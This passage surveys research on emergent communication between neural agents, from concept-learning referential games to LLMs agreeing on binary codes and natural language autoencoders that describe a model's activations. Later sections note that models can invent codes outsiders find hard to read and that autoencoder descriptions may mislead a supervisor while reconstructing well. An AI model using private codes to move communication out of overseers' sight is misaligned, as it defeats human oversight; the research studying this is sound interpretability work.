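In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) tested whether discrete messages can improve visual learning. A teacher network turns one altered copy of a photograph into 256 bits, and a student network predicts each bit from another copy. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The student never receives the message, so the task is closer to producing matching descriptions than to communicating one.

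With no distractors, the networks could succeed by giving every photograph the same message, which would fail in a referential game because the receiver couldn't tell the candidates apart. Zaher and colleagues prevent this by adding a loss term that spreads out the outputs and discourages redundant bits.

| Method | Linear probe, ImageNet | Image retrieval score | Linear probe, plant and animal species |
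|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (continuous) | 76.3% | 35.7 | 36.6% |
| SimDINO (continuous) | 75.3% | 38.6 | 36.2% |
| Binary messages | 76.7% | 43.4 | 53.2% |
| Binary messages with periodic resets | 77.8% | 50.6 | 29.7% |

Zaher and colleagues trained all four systems with the same architecture for 100 passes through ImageNet. The retrieval score measures how well a system finds other images of the same class. In the last version, they repeatedly replaced the layers that produce the bits with new, random ones, so the visual network couldn't adapt to a single code. This version had the best linear probe score on ImageNet but the worst on photographs of species, so a high score on one collection doesn't guarantee useful representations for another.

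In this system, the messages themselves also carried much of the information about categories. Retrieval using only the 256 bits of the message scored 47.6, close to the 50.6 from the visual network's continuous output. Using just 32 of the bits scored 40.4, still better than SimDINO's continuous representations. One bit seemed to separate pictures with people from pictures without them, across classes as different as a fish and a French horn.

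Omoto and Taniguchi completely separate visual learning from learning to communicate. Both agents use DINOv2, a visual network trained without labels, which stays frozen while they learn to communicate in a game with 128 candidates. A linear probe on that network would therefore give the same score before and after the game, regardless of what the messages came to mean.

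## Games about concepts: several targets and levels of generality

Almost every game described so far has one correct candidate per round, which leaves the meaning of many messages unclear. Suppose the sender sees a blue circle, and the receiver picks it out from a red square and a green triangle. The message could mean "blue", "circle" or "blue circle", because all three lead to the same choice. If the receiver still succeeds when a blue square is added as a distractor, the message must convey more than "blue". But no choice of distractors can show that a message means only "blue", because a more specific description that fits the target always works at least as well.

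Giving the receiver a different view doesn't solve the problem alone. If the matching candidate is a blue square and the distractors are a red triangle and a green star, a receiver that interprets the message as "blue circle" would still pick the square as the closest match. A single blue circle also doesn't show the sender whether colour or shape matters.

In a game with several targets, the sender might see a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, and the receiver must accept everything blue and reject everything else. A message meaning "blue circle" fails because the receiver rejects the square. In Denamganaï's definition of a multi-target game, the receiver scores each candidate independently and succeeds to the extent that every target scores higher than every distractor. With one target, this is the ordinary referential game.

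The class-level games avoided the ambiguity because each photograph belonged to exactly one class. In a game about concepts, a stimulus such as a blue circle belongs to many concepts at once, so the rule for which stimuli count as the same changes from round to round. Each concept divides the stimuli into members and non-members, and the sender has to work out from examples which division applies.

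### Mu and Goodman's three games

Mu and Goodman defined three versions of such games in 2021. In each, a hidden concept c labels every possible input 1 if it is a member and 0 if it isn't. The sender, which they call the teacher, gets a set of labeled inputs and writes a message. The receiver, or student, gets the message and a set of unlabeled inputs, and has to predict their labels.

| Game | Sender's targets | Receiver's inputs |
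|---|---|---|
| Reference | One | The same as the sender's |
| Set-reference | Several | The same as the sender's |
| Concept | Several | New inputs, labelled by the same concept |

In Denamganaï's terms, the set-reference game is stimulus-focused, while the concept game is object-focused, with the concept as the object. On this reading, Mu and Goodman combined features that already had names, and their contribution was to show how the combination affects the language.

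As Carmeli and colleagues describe the design, the sender encodes each target as a vector and averages the vectors. It does the same for the distractors, and then turns the two averages into a message. If the receiver scores each candidate by the usual dot product of the decoded message z and the candidate's encoding u, the probability that the candidate is a member is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · u))

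The receiver accepts every candidate with a probability above one half. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, which averages

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the candidates, where y is the true label. In the single-target game, a softmax makes the candidates compete for a total probability of 1. Here the receiver makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each one.

The concept game is a form of binary classification. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, uses a learned list of weights to determine which inputs count as members. In the concept game, the decoded message z replaces those weights, so each new message creates a new classifier. In the classification games described earlier, the receiver instead uses the same class vectors for every message, and the message describes a sample to be sorted into one of the classes.

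The concept game also resembles few-shot classification, in which a network gets a few labelled examples of a new category and must then label further examples. In the concept game, one network sees the labelled examples, another sees the unlabelled ones, and only a discrete message connects them. The set-reference game has no new examples to label, so a message that merely identifies the sender's targets is enough.

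### A round about "red or triangle"

A set of targets can represent concepts that no single object could exemplify, such as a disjunction ("red or triangle") or a negation ("not red"). Suppose the concept is "red or triangle" and the sender gets these four inputs:

- a red circle (member);
- a blue triangle (member);
- a blue circle (non-member);
- a green square (non-member).

In the concept game, the receiver gets four new inputs. Two are members of the concept (a red square and a green triangle) and two aren't (a blue square and a green circle). Suppose also that the sender's two members happen to be in the upper half of their pictures and its two non-members in the lower half, while the receiver's shapes are placed at random. The table shows how many inputs a receiver would label correctly if it understood each message literally.

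| Meaning of the message | Set-reference game, same four inputs | Concept game, four new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 3 | 3 |
| "Triangle" | 3 | 3 |
| "Red triangle" | 2 | 2 |
| "In the upper half" | 4 | 2 on average |
| "Red circle or blue triangle" | 4 | 2 |
| "Red or triangle" | 4 | 4 |

A receiver that hears "red" correctly accepts the red square and rejects the blue square and the green circle, but it wrongly rejects the green triangle. If it hears "red triangle", it rejects all four objects, including the two members. The list "red circle or blue triangle" describes the sender's members exactly but fits neither of the receiver's.

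The two changes to the game therefore make different messages inadequate. With several targets, "red" and "triangle" are inadequate because each covers only one of the sender's two members. Separate inputs also make it inadequate to list the members or rely on an accident of position, both of which a set-reference game would reward as highly as the concept itself.

Even the concept game can leave the meaning of a message ambiguous. A message meaning "red or a triangle, but not both" would also fit all eight inputs, because neither player has a red triangle. This problem is common in few-shot learning, where a few examples fit many rules. The agents have to favour the kinds of rule that were common in training.

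The way the sender combines its inputs can add to the difficulty. Averaging the raw attributes of a red circle and a blue triangle would give half red, half blue, half circle and half triangle. A red triangle and a blue circle have the same average, although a blue circle isn't a member of the concept. The sender's encoder can keep the two pairs distinct by representing combinations such as "red circle" before averaging, but it has to learn to do so. The concept "red" doesn't have this problem, because every member contributes to the same entry.

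Scores in these games must also be read differently from scores in the single-target game. In this example, a receiver that rejects everything is right half the time, and one that applies only half of the disjunction is right 75 percent of the time.

### How systematic the languages became

Mu and Goodman used images of coloured shapes and photographs of birds. They concluded that, by several measures, the games with sets made the languages much more systematic and easier to interpret than the reference game did. They argued that the ordinary reference game had led to the uninterpretable codes of earlier work, because agents that communicate about one object in a shared context tend to overfit.

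One of their measures, adjusted mutual information, is 1 when messages and concepts correspond one to one and about 0 when they are matched at random. Carmeli and colleagues report that the highest value in Mu and Goodman's study was 0.66, so the agents often used the same message for the same concept but were far from having one fixed name for each.

High adjusted mutual information doesn't prove that the parts of a message have their own meanings. Carmeli and colleagues trained agents on QR codes that each encoded five words, such as "circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic". Messages and phrases corresponded almost one to one, so the score was at least 0.94. Yet changing "ceramic" to "leather" changed all five symbols in the message, because the agents had names for whole phrases rather than for single words such as "red".

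Mu and Goodman therefore also looked for logical operations inside the messages, by learning to approximate the message for a complex concept from the messages for simpler ones. If a language treats negation systematically, for instance, the same learned operation should turn the message for "red" into the message for "not red" and the message for "blue" into the message for "not blue". This test is stricter than checking for consistent naming, because a code with an unrelated name for every concept would be consistent but still fail it.

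### Telling the sender which attributes matter

In 2022, Xenia Ohmer and colleagues resolved the ambiguity differently, by telling the sender which attributes of the target matter. The receiver must find an object that shares those attributes. If the sender's object is a red dotted circle, the concept is "circle" when only shape matters and "red dotted circle" when all three attributes matter. Concepts thus form a hierarchy from general to specific, and the agents have to communicate at the level each round requires.

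This design qualifies Denamganaï's claim that a single-target game can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". Suppose only colour matters, the receiver's matching candidate is a blue square, and one distractor is a red circle. A message meaning "blue" identifies the square, but one meaning "blue circle" fits both candidates equally well, so the receiver has to guess. One target is enough here because the sender doesn't have to infer the concept and the receiver's object can differ from the sender's in every irrelevant attribute.

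The agents learned the game and could also communicate about concepts they hadn't met in training. They expressed general concepts implicitly, by leaving out irrelevant attributes, and explicitly, by using symbols to mark attributes as irrelevant. In a hypothetical code with one symbol per attribute, "circle" would be "C" under the implicit strategy and "C–any–any" under the explicit one, and a red dotted circle would be "C–R–D" under both. Ohmer and colleagues found that the messages reflected the structure of the hierarchy, which suggests that having to refer at several levels encourages messages made of reusable parts.

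*Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025) combines this hierarchy with Mu and Goodman's sets. Each player gets ten targets and ten distractors, and the receiver's objects differ from the sender's. A concept fixes between one attribute and all of them. The distractors share anything from none of the fixed attributes to all but one.

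The researchers withheld either the most specific or the most generic concepts in the hierarchy from training. In the "to specific" condition, the agents never saw concepts that fix every attribute, such as "small blue circle". In the "to generic" condition, they never saw concepts that fix only one, such as "circle". Accuracy on the training and validation concepts was at least 97 percent in both conditions.

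The table gives the accuracy on the withheld concepts, where a receiver that gave every object the same answer would score 50 percent. It also gives two scores for comparison, both calculated for a receiver that takes messages literally. The first is the score if the sender always left out one attribute of a specific concept, assuming that every level of similarity between targets and distractors is equally common. The second is the score if the sender always added one unnecessary attribute to a general concept, such as "blue circle" for "circle".

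| Attributes, values of each | To specific | If one attribute were missing | To generic | If one attribute were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 92% | 94% | 71% | 63% |
| 3, 8 | 85% | 94% | 68% | 56% |
| 3, 16 | 82% | 94% | 63% | 53% |
| 4, 4 | 95% | 97% | 82% | 63% |
| 4, 8 | 95% | 97% | 82% | 56% |
| 5, 4 | 96% | 98% | 84% | 63% |

The high scores in the "to specific" condition don't prove that the messages named every attribute. Omitting an attribute matters only when the distractors share all the others, so incomplete messages would have scored slightly higher. The messages themselves are better evidence, and from them Kobrock and colleagues concluded that the agents combined learned parts into new messages.

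The "to generic" scores are lower but in one respect more impressive, since they exceed what overly specific messages would achieve. In this condition the agents reused many messages from training, as Kobrock and colleagues had predicted. In training, a concept such as "blue circle" sometimes appeared among distractors that shared neither attribute, so a message meaning only "circle" would have been enough. The agents could have learned a word for "circle" this way without ever being given "circle" as the concept.

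Training on more specific concepts also left more ambiguity. The normalised mutual information between messages and concepts in training ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 for agents trained on these concepts, compared with 0.84 to 0.95 for agents trained on more general ones.

### Learning words first and phrases second

The agents in these experiments learned general and specific concepts together. Carmeli and colleagues separated the two in work presented at ICLR in 2025 and posted in January 2026. In the "decompose" step of their method, "composition through decomposition" (CtD), the agents learn one word for each basic concept. They then combine those words to describe whole objects in the "compose" step.

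In the game's decompose step, the sender gets 20 targets that share exactly one concept, such as "triangle", and no distractors. The receiver gets one target and 20 distractors and picks one candidate, as in an ordinary referential game. A receiver that guessed at random would pick the target in about 5 percent of rounds.

The sender averages its encodings of the 20 targets, which makes the shared concept stand out. In an artificial dataset called Thing, for example, each object has five attributes with ten possible values each. The input is a list with a 1 for every value the object has and a 0 for every value it lacks. If 20 random objects are all triangles, the entry for "triangle" averages 1 and the entry for any particular colour averages about 0.1. With a single target, five entries equal 1 and nothing marks "triangle" as the concept. Two random triangles have no other attribute in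 common 66 percent of the time, and three have none in common to all of them 96 percent of the time. (The real sender averages after its encoder has transformed the inputs, so it has to preserve this pattern.)

The codebook then replaces the averaged vector z with the nearest word vector w. Training adds a penalty for the distance between them:

‖sg[z] − w‖² + ‖z − sg[w]‖²

Here sg means "stop gradient", which treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term moves the word towards the sender's output, and the second moves the output towards the word. Over many rounds, each word settles near the averages for one concept.

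In the compose step, the targets share several concepts, such as "blue" and "triangle". If the phrase has n concepts, the sender sends the n words closest to its vector, in no meaningful order. The test phrases never appear in training. For example, agents tested on "red square" have seen red things and squares but have never had to describe a red square.

The researchers scored the messages with a measure from *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024). An algorithm pairs each word with at most one human concept so that the pairs cover as many uses of the words as possible, and the score is the share of uses covered. In one failed run with ten digits, the sender used only four words, and the score was 0.40.

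The table compares agents that skipped the first step, agents that went straight from the first step to the test (zero-shot), and agents that trained on both steps. Each cell gives accuracy, then the concept-matching score.

| Data | Compose step only | Decompose step only (zero-shot) | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing, five concepts | 25%, 0.25 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes, four concepts | 26%, 0.47 | 81%, 1.00 | 99%, 1.00 |
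| Two handwritten digits | 41%, 0.58 | 89%, 0.96 | 81%, 0.95 |
| QR codes, five concepts | 98%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 95%, 0.17 |

The zero-shot results are the strongest evidence of composition in any of these games. Agents that had only ever used one word at a time described new combinations of four or five concepts with words that matched the human ones perfectly. With digits, further training reduced accuracy, which Carmeli and colleagues attribute partly to the conflict between winning the game and staying close to the codebook.

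The QR codes carry the same information as the Thing objects, but no part of a code looks like "red" or "triangle". Agents trained only on whole phrases won almost every round with words that matched hardly any concepts, so they were hashing. Training them on single concepts first didn't prevent hashing, because the agents abandoned their first words once they trained on whole phrases.

The first step helped only a little on everyday photographs from MSCOCO, raising accuracy from 63 to 65 percent and the concept-matching score from 0.58 to 0.64. One likely reason is that the photographs in the first step showed one object and those in the second showed two or three. A similar mismatch lowered accuracy on digits, which was 71 percent when the first step used pictures of single digits and 81 percent when it used pictures of two.

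### How much the sets contributed

Carmeli and colleagues argue that several targets are crucial for learning concepts. When they used fewer targets in the decompose step, every measure of compositional structure fell. For the codebook, going from two targets to one made the scores for Thing objects nearly random. But the accuracy of the Gumbel-softmax and quantized systems rose, and the researchers suggest that the agents had switched to low-level features, at least with shapes.

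This comparison probably changed more than the number of targets. The quantized system already won 82 percent of rounds with 20 Thing objects as targets. A sender that sees one such object can't know which of its five attributes the receiver's target shares, so it could hardly match that score with one word unless the receiver was looking for the same object. If the receiver was, the one-target version also brought back the stimulus-focused shortcut, and losing the separate views may have caused part of the damage.

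The same trade-off appeared with photographs in the compose step. With a single target instead of 20, accuracy on MSCOCO rose from 65 to 92 percent, while the concept-matching score fell from 0.64 to 0.36. For coloured shapes, accuracy fell to 70 percent and the concept-matching score to 0.88. The number of targets made little difference only for Thing objects and QR codes, because there a full phrase identifies exactly one object and the 20 targets are identical.

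Several targets are not enough on their own. In the decompose step with Thing objects, Gumbel-softmax agents saw 20 targets and still won only 35 percent of rounds, using 15 words for 50 concepts. The researchers also ran a game much like Mu and Goodman's, in which both agents had targets and distractors. On new phrases from the four datasets other than QR codes, codebook agents that skipped the decompose step classified 67 to 79 percent of the candidates correctly, with concept-matching scores from 0.26 to 0.56. With the decompose step, accuracy rose to between 84 and 99.5 percent, and the scores to between 0.61 and 0.97.

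The two-step method helped only the codebook. For Thing objects, it lowered Gumbel-softmax accuracy from 99 to 74 percent and left the concept-matching score at about 0.25. The codebook system also gets help that a person describing an object wouldn't have. The experimenter sets the number of words to match the phrase, and usually the vocabulary size to match the number of concepts. The sender can't repeat a word, so it has no proper way to describe the number 11.

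Carmeli and colleagues tested only concepts that combine attributes with "and". Their sender didn't need distractors because a shared attribute is visible in the targets alone. "Not red" is harder to recognise without a red counterexample, because if there were three equally common colours, four random objects would all be non-red about 20 percent of the time. Their results therefore don't show that a sender could do without distractors for the negations and disjunctions in Mu and Goodman's games.

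The experimenter also chose the concepts. Someone has to know which 20 pictures have only "triangle" in common, and Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that this supervision steers the network towards the concepts the experimenter wants.

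## Agents that already know categories: labelled training and pretrained models

Experimenters can also bring in categories from outside the game. They can teach an agent the names of objects while it learns to play, or start with networks already trained on labelled pictures or human language.

### Teaching the sender to name images

In their 2016 paper, Lazaridou and colleagues tried teaching object names to the informed sender, which had a vocabulary of 100 symbols. At each training step, the sender either played the game or classified a photograph under one of 100 object names, with equal probability. The two tasks shared the layer that turns a photograph into the sender's internal vector. They probably also shared the layer that chooses the symbol, because otherwise nothing would tie the label "dog" to a particular symbol.

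The agents still learned to coordinate fully. The sender used 88 symbols, up from 38 without the labelling task, and purity rose from 41 to 70 percent. Part of this rise comes from the extra symbols, since smaller groups of concepts are purer by chance, but purity above chance also rose, from 23 to 37 points.

In 632 test pairs, the target was one of the 100 labelled kinds of object. The sender used the object's correct name in 47 percent of these pairs, compared with 1 percent for random choice. Sending a different symbol hardly ever made the agents lose a round. The game rewards any symbol that separates the target from one distractor, so the labelling task influenced which symbols the sender used but did not fully determine them.

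To test whether people could understand the code, the researchers trained the agents on a different collection of photographs while the sender kept practising the same 100 names. They then replaced the sender's symbol with the matching English word for 298 pairs of pictures. People who had described these pictures for another project had used one of the 100 words in only 8 percent of the pairs, so the sender usually had no exact name for what the picture showed.

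For each pair of pictures, ten people picked the one that seemed more related to the word. They chose the target 68 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. They would get the same score if they could identify the target from the word in 36 percent of cases and guessed in the rest. Some correct choices depended on loose associations. All ten people chose a stretch of sea for "dolphin", and eight of ten chose a patch of land for "fence". Such words can distinguish one picture from the other, but they would be misleading as descriptions.

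### Vision networks trained before the game

*Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) studied how an agent's existing categories affect its language. The objects belonged to 64 classes, such as "tiny red cube", each combining one of four colours, one of four sizes and one of four shapes. The game was object-focused because the sender and receiver could see a tiny red cube from different angles and against different walls. Before the game, each agent's vision network learned to sort pictures into the same 64 classes.

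The researchers gave some networks a bias by changing the labels in this earlier training. An ordinary label, y₀, gives the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The changed label is

y = σ · yᵣ + (1 − σ) · y₀

where yᵣ spreads its probability equally over the other classes that share an attribute with the right one, and σ sets the strength of the bias. There are 16 red classes. With a colour bias and σ = 0.6, the label for a tiny red cube gives that class 0.4 and each of the other 15 red classes 0.04. The network then learns similar vectors for all red objects.

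The agents played the game with these networks frozen, so Ohmer and colleagues could trace differences between the languages to differences in vision. They found that the biases affected both how the messages grouped objects and what the messages conveyed.

They also tested the reverse influence by letting the vision networks learn from the game while still training them on classification. When a language divided the objects by certain attributes, the agents came to represent those attributes more accurately, and the partners' representations grew more alike. They then paired agents that had many different biases and calculated which biases would persist if success in the game determined how common each one became. The results suggest that vision may adapt partly to make useful distinctions easier to communicate.

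The same three attributes defined both the classes in the earlier training and the right answers in the game, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a game requires distinctions that the agents didn't learn in that training.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) tested such cases in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, using seven existing vision networks with different designs and training. Most had learned from ImageNet's labels, one from a different labelled collection, and one from ImageNet without labels. The researchers froze these networks and trained only small added layers that write and read messages. Each message was a list of 16 or 64 decimal numbers, so the agents did not have to agree on discrete symbols.

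The game was stimulus-focused, with 63 random ImageNet photographs as distractors. The agents then took two harder tests without further training. One used 31 distractors from the target's class, such as other magpies, and the other used 52 new classes, such as kinds of tree and human professions. The table gives accuracy with messages of 64 numbers. Its last row gives my calculation of the highest accuracy possible when the sender conveys only the class, assuming all classes are equally common.

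| Agents | Random distractors | Distractors from the target's class | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same vision network | 98.6% | 47.4% | 94.8% |
| Pairs with different vision networks | 99.2% | 48.6% | 82.2% |
| All seven networks trained together | 98.2% | 36.5% | 72.2% |
| Ceiling for class names | 97% | 3% | 58% |

The messages clearly conveyed more than the class. But distractors from the target's class were much more likely to mislead the receiver than random ones, even though there were only half as many. This fits the idea that the networks' earlier training made members of a class look alike to them.

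Results were more uneven on photographs of celebrities' faces, where pairs with the same vision network won 98 percent of rounds and pairs with different networks won 48 percent. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that agents with different networks are less likely to settle on the low-level features that distinguish one face from another. If so, giving agents different vision networks has some of the effect of giving them different pictures. Dessì and colleagues' symbols likewise matched classes better when the agents had separate vision networks.

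The agents did no better than chance on random noise, although they had always seen identical photographs in training. Dessì and colleagues' agents, which learned to see by playing the game, did far better than chance on noise after similar training. Pretrained vision probably helps keep agents from communicating about noise, but it doesn't guarantee this, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents also had a pretrained network and could still do so.

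To see what the messages contained, Mahaut and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each message as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature responded to black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including one drawing. Among photographs of places, the images with the same feature showed killer whales and people in black clothes against snow or other white surfaces, but no dogs. The feature had looked like a category, but it partly encoded a dark shape on a light background.

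New agents learned an existing code easily. Mahaut and colleagues froze a trained pair or community and added one agent with a different vision network, training only its message layer. With messages of 64 numbers, every new agent reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Pitzer and Mihai's agents needed much more retraining to change partners, but those agents had different senses and used discrete messages. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that their own agents' vision networks must already have extracted similar features, although they found no significant correlation between how similar two networks' representations were and how well the agents communicated.

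### Vision-language models that invent words

Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, can play the game without being trained for it because they can follow instructions in English. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

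The sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders, and the sender described one of them. The game was therefore stimulus-focused with full observability. The images were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated shapes. Each result comes from 300 rounds, and random guessing would win 10 percent of them. GPT-4o did best when describing the images in ordinary English.

| Word limit | Flags | Photographs | Shapes |
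|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 | 97% | 100% | 95% |

One word is usually enough to pick out one of ten varied photographs, because a category name often fits only one of them. One word works less well for the computer-generated scenes, which contain several objects and share the same few shapes and colours. With a one-word limit, GPT-4o sometimes invented words without being told to. Invented words accounted for 14 percent of its descriptions of photographs, 46 percent for flags and 64 percent for shapes. Some were compounds such as "Surfdog", while others, such as "Zylo", had no obvious meaning. With a two-word limit it invented almost none, and Qwen2-VL never did in this condition.

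In another condition, the researchers told the sender to invent a concise language for the ten images. With descriptions of about ten characters, pairs of GPT-4o agents won 89 percent of rounds with images of flags, compared with 79 percent when they used English. The invented language also did better than English on photographs at every length tested. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that agents can develop codes more efficient than natural language.

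The gain depends on whether the dictionary counts as part of the message, because the character count covers only the description and not the definitions. GPT-4o's invented dictionaries had 10.6 entries on average, close to one for each of the ten images, so a dictionary can work as a list of names for particular pictures. In one example, the sender defined "Lionblade" as a lion holding a sword and gave its dictionary to the receiver before the round. In other tests, the receiver had to invent its own dictionary from the same images.

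To test how much of the invented language was still English, fifteen people took the receiver's place with ten artificial flags, without seeing the sender's dictionary. They chose correctly 85 percent of the time from five-word English descriptions and 43 percent of the time from single invented words. GPT-4o, also without the dictionary, scored 97 and 71 percent respectively. The invented words evidently kept some English meaning, but an unknown part of the drop is due to the shorter messages. When instructed to, models could also develop codes that outsiders found harder to understand.

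### Frozen language models with a new code

In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) made it harder for the agents to rely on English by using strings of letters as objects and limiting messages to an alphabet of two other letters. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two language models from different companies. The researchers never changed the models' weights.

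The agents learned through changes to their prompts, the written instructions that each model gets. After some rounds, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a record of one agent's successes and failures and proposed a new prompt for that agent. An optimizer kept the new prompt if it scored better. Each agent could also see a record of up to 19 earlier rounds. Apart from the message, the only information the two agents shared about a round was whether the receiver had chosen correctly.

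In the easier game, each object had four letters from an alphabet of eight, which makes 4,096 possible objects. Each message had 12 binary symbols, so there were exactly enough messages for every object to have its own. The receiver chose among eight candidates. The table shows accuracy on objects the agents had never played with.

| Prompts | Without earlier rounds in view | With earlier rounds in view |
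|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Optimized without earlier rounds | 45% | Not tested |
| Optimized with earlier rounds | 91% | 89% |

A receiver that guessed at random would win 12.5 percent of rounds, but the researchers used a stricter baseline of 58.9 percent. A receiver that doesn't know the code can reach this score by matching patterns of repetition. For example, if the second and third parts of a message are identical, it can look for an object whose second and third letters are identical.

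The successful code gave each letter its own sequence of three binary symbols. Both agents' final prompts stated this rule, which explains why they no longer needed to see earlier rounds. The result also shows that the agents drew on existing knowledge, because numbering the letters and writing the numbers in binary is an obvious choice for a model trained on human text. The same model also rewrote both prompts, which could have made agreement easier, although it handled each agent separately. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the code's structure came from prior knowledge.

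In the harder game, an object had three letters from an alphabet of six, and a message had eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take nine symbols, three per letter. But there are only 216 objects and 256 messages, so a code can still give every object a different message if it treats the whole object as one number in base six. If k stands for 3, b for 5 and q for 4, then "kbq" is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary.

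The original system won only 11 percent of rounds with 20 candidates. The receiver was right 97 percent of the time when the researchers gave it the sender's rule, and 6 percent when they didn't. So the receiver could do the arithmetic but hadn't discovered the rule, much as Künkele and Dobnik's receiver could follow English descriptions but struggled to agree on a new code.

Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record for longer, and trained the sender first. One of ten runs reached 88 percent accuracy on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14 percent. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the prompts instead, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87 percent. Those four runs used the same trained sender, so they show only that the receiver could learn an existing code more reliably.

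Each object in these games has only one written form, so the sender and receiver see the same string. The results show that frozen models can agree on a systematic code, but the games therefore don't test whether the models can use one to name a category.

### English descriptions of a model's activations

In natural language autoencoders, the sender already writes English, but it is hard to know whether to trust what it writes. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that hold the intermediate results of its calculations and that people can't read directly. Denamganaï credits the autoencoder design to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and, independently, to Chalnev.

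The two models in an autoencoder both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser describes one activation, h, in a short English text, z, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from z alone. At first, the verbaliser learns to imitate descriptions written by another language model. The pair then trains to reduce the average of

1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and cos is cosine similarity. This is a generative referential game, with the activation as the target. The imitation stage gives the verbaliser its English, but the later loss doesn't check whether a description is true.

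A person supervising the model might instead want to know whether the description supports a specific claim, such as "the user is asking about trademark rules". Denamganaï treats this as a discriminative game in which the candidates are short accounts of the conversation. The game is also object-focused, because paraphrases of an account count as views of one object.

To test this, Denamganaï took 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Qwen2.5-7B processed the text of each one, and Denamganaï recorded one of its activations from near the end. A language model read each conversation and wrote short accounts of its topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. Various readers then had to pick the true account in two tests:

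- **Identification:** the wrong options were accounts of eight other conversations.
- **Discrimination:** the wrong options were up to eight edited versions of the true account, each with one or two claims changed. For instance, an edit might turn "reality-shifting" into "time-traveling".

A reader's score is the share of wrong options that it ranks below the true account. Some edited accounts look suspicious even to a reader with no evidence, so Denamganaï also measured each reader's score when it got the evidence from a different conversation. The gain is

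gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

The judge, a separate language model, scored 0.615 with the right descriptions and 0.563 with the wrong ones, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 percent.

| Reader and evidence | Identification score | Discrimination gain, original wording | Discrimination gain, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
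| Judge reading the conversation | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge reading the description | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor reading the description | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor using the activation | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe using the activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

In the identification test, the four readers that didn't see the conversation had gains of 58 to 74 percent. The descriptions were therefore good enough to tell conversations apart, but they helped little in checking a specific claim.

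When Denamganaï reworded the true account, the small gains of the reconstructor and the probe fell to levels that could be due to chance. These readers had apparently matched the original wording, which corresponds to responding to one view of an object instead of the object itself in an object-focused game. The judge kept its gain, so the descriptions carried a little information about the claims themselves. But with only 96 conversations, the judge's advantage over the other readers on paraphrases was not statistically significant.

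### Why a good reconstruction can hide this

Developers usually evaluate these autoencoders by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. As in Lewis's game, a consistent relabelling doesn't affect this score. If the verbaliser swapped "trademark" and "copyright" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would choose the false account in any test that depended on those words.

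A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are reliable, though relabelling isn't necessarily what went wrong here. Denamganaï tested this by giving Qwen's descriptions to the reconstructor from Gemma-3-12B's autoencoder. It had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, yet its discrimination gain was 18.1 percent, about the same as the 17.8 percent for Qwen's own reconstructor. The results for Gemma's descriptions were mixed. Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's with the original wording, which suggests some private conventions, but did worse with paraphrases.

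Denamganaï's preferred explanation is that the training never compares a true description with a false one. A description of the general subject may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation, and one wrong detail may add little error. This fits Ben Zion and colleagues' theory that reconstruction rewards giving similar inputs the same message. A supervisor checking a claim needs to tell such inputs apart. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that began with implausible descriptions explained 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for the standard version. However, a judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard version.

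The conversation test alone can't establish this explanation. The linear probe, which used the activation directly, also recovered few of the details. The activation may not have held them in an easily usable form, in which case a better training objective for the descriptions would not have helped much. Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. For Gemma, the judge's gain was 26 percent with the autoencoder's descriptions and 19 percent with those of an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations rather than to help rebuild them. But the oracle got only a general request to describe the text, which is not how its developers trained it.

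The conversation was bound to be the best evidence in this test, because it determines whether each account is true. The near-perfect scores from reading it are also partly due to filtering, since Denamganaï removed edited accounts that another judge failed to reject after reading the conversation.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

A second experiment concerned whether a hint had caused a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion. If the model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï put the same kind of hint on the answer that the model had already chosen without one. In both cases the conversation shows a hint followed by a matching answer, so they can be distinguished only by the run without the hint.

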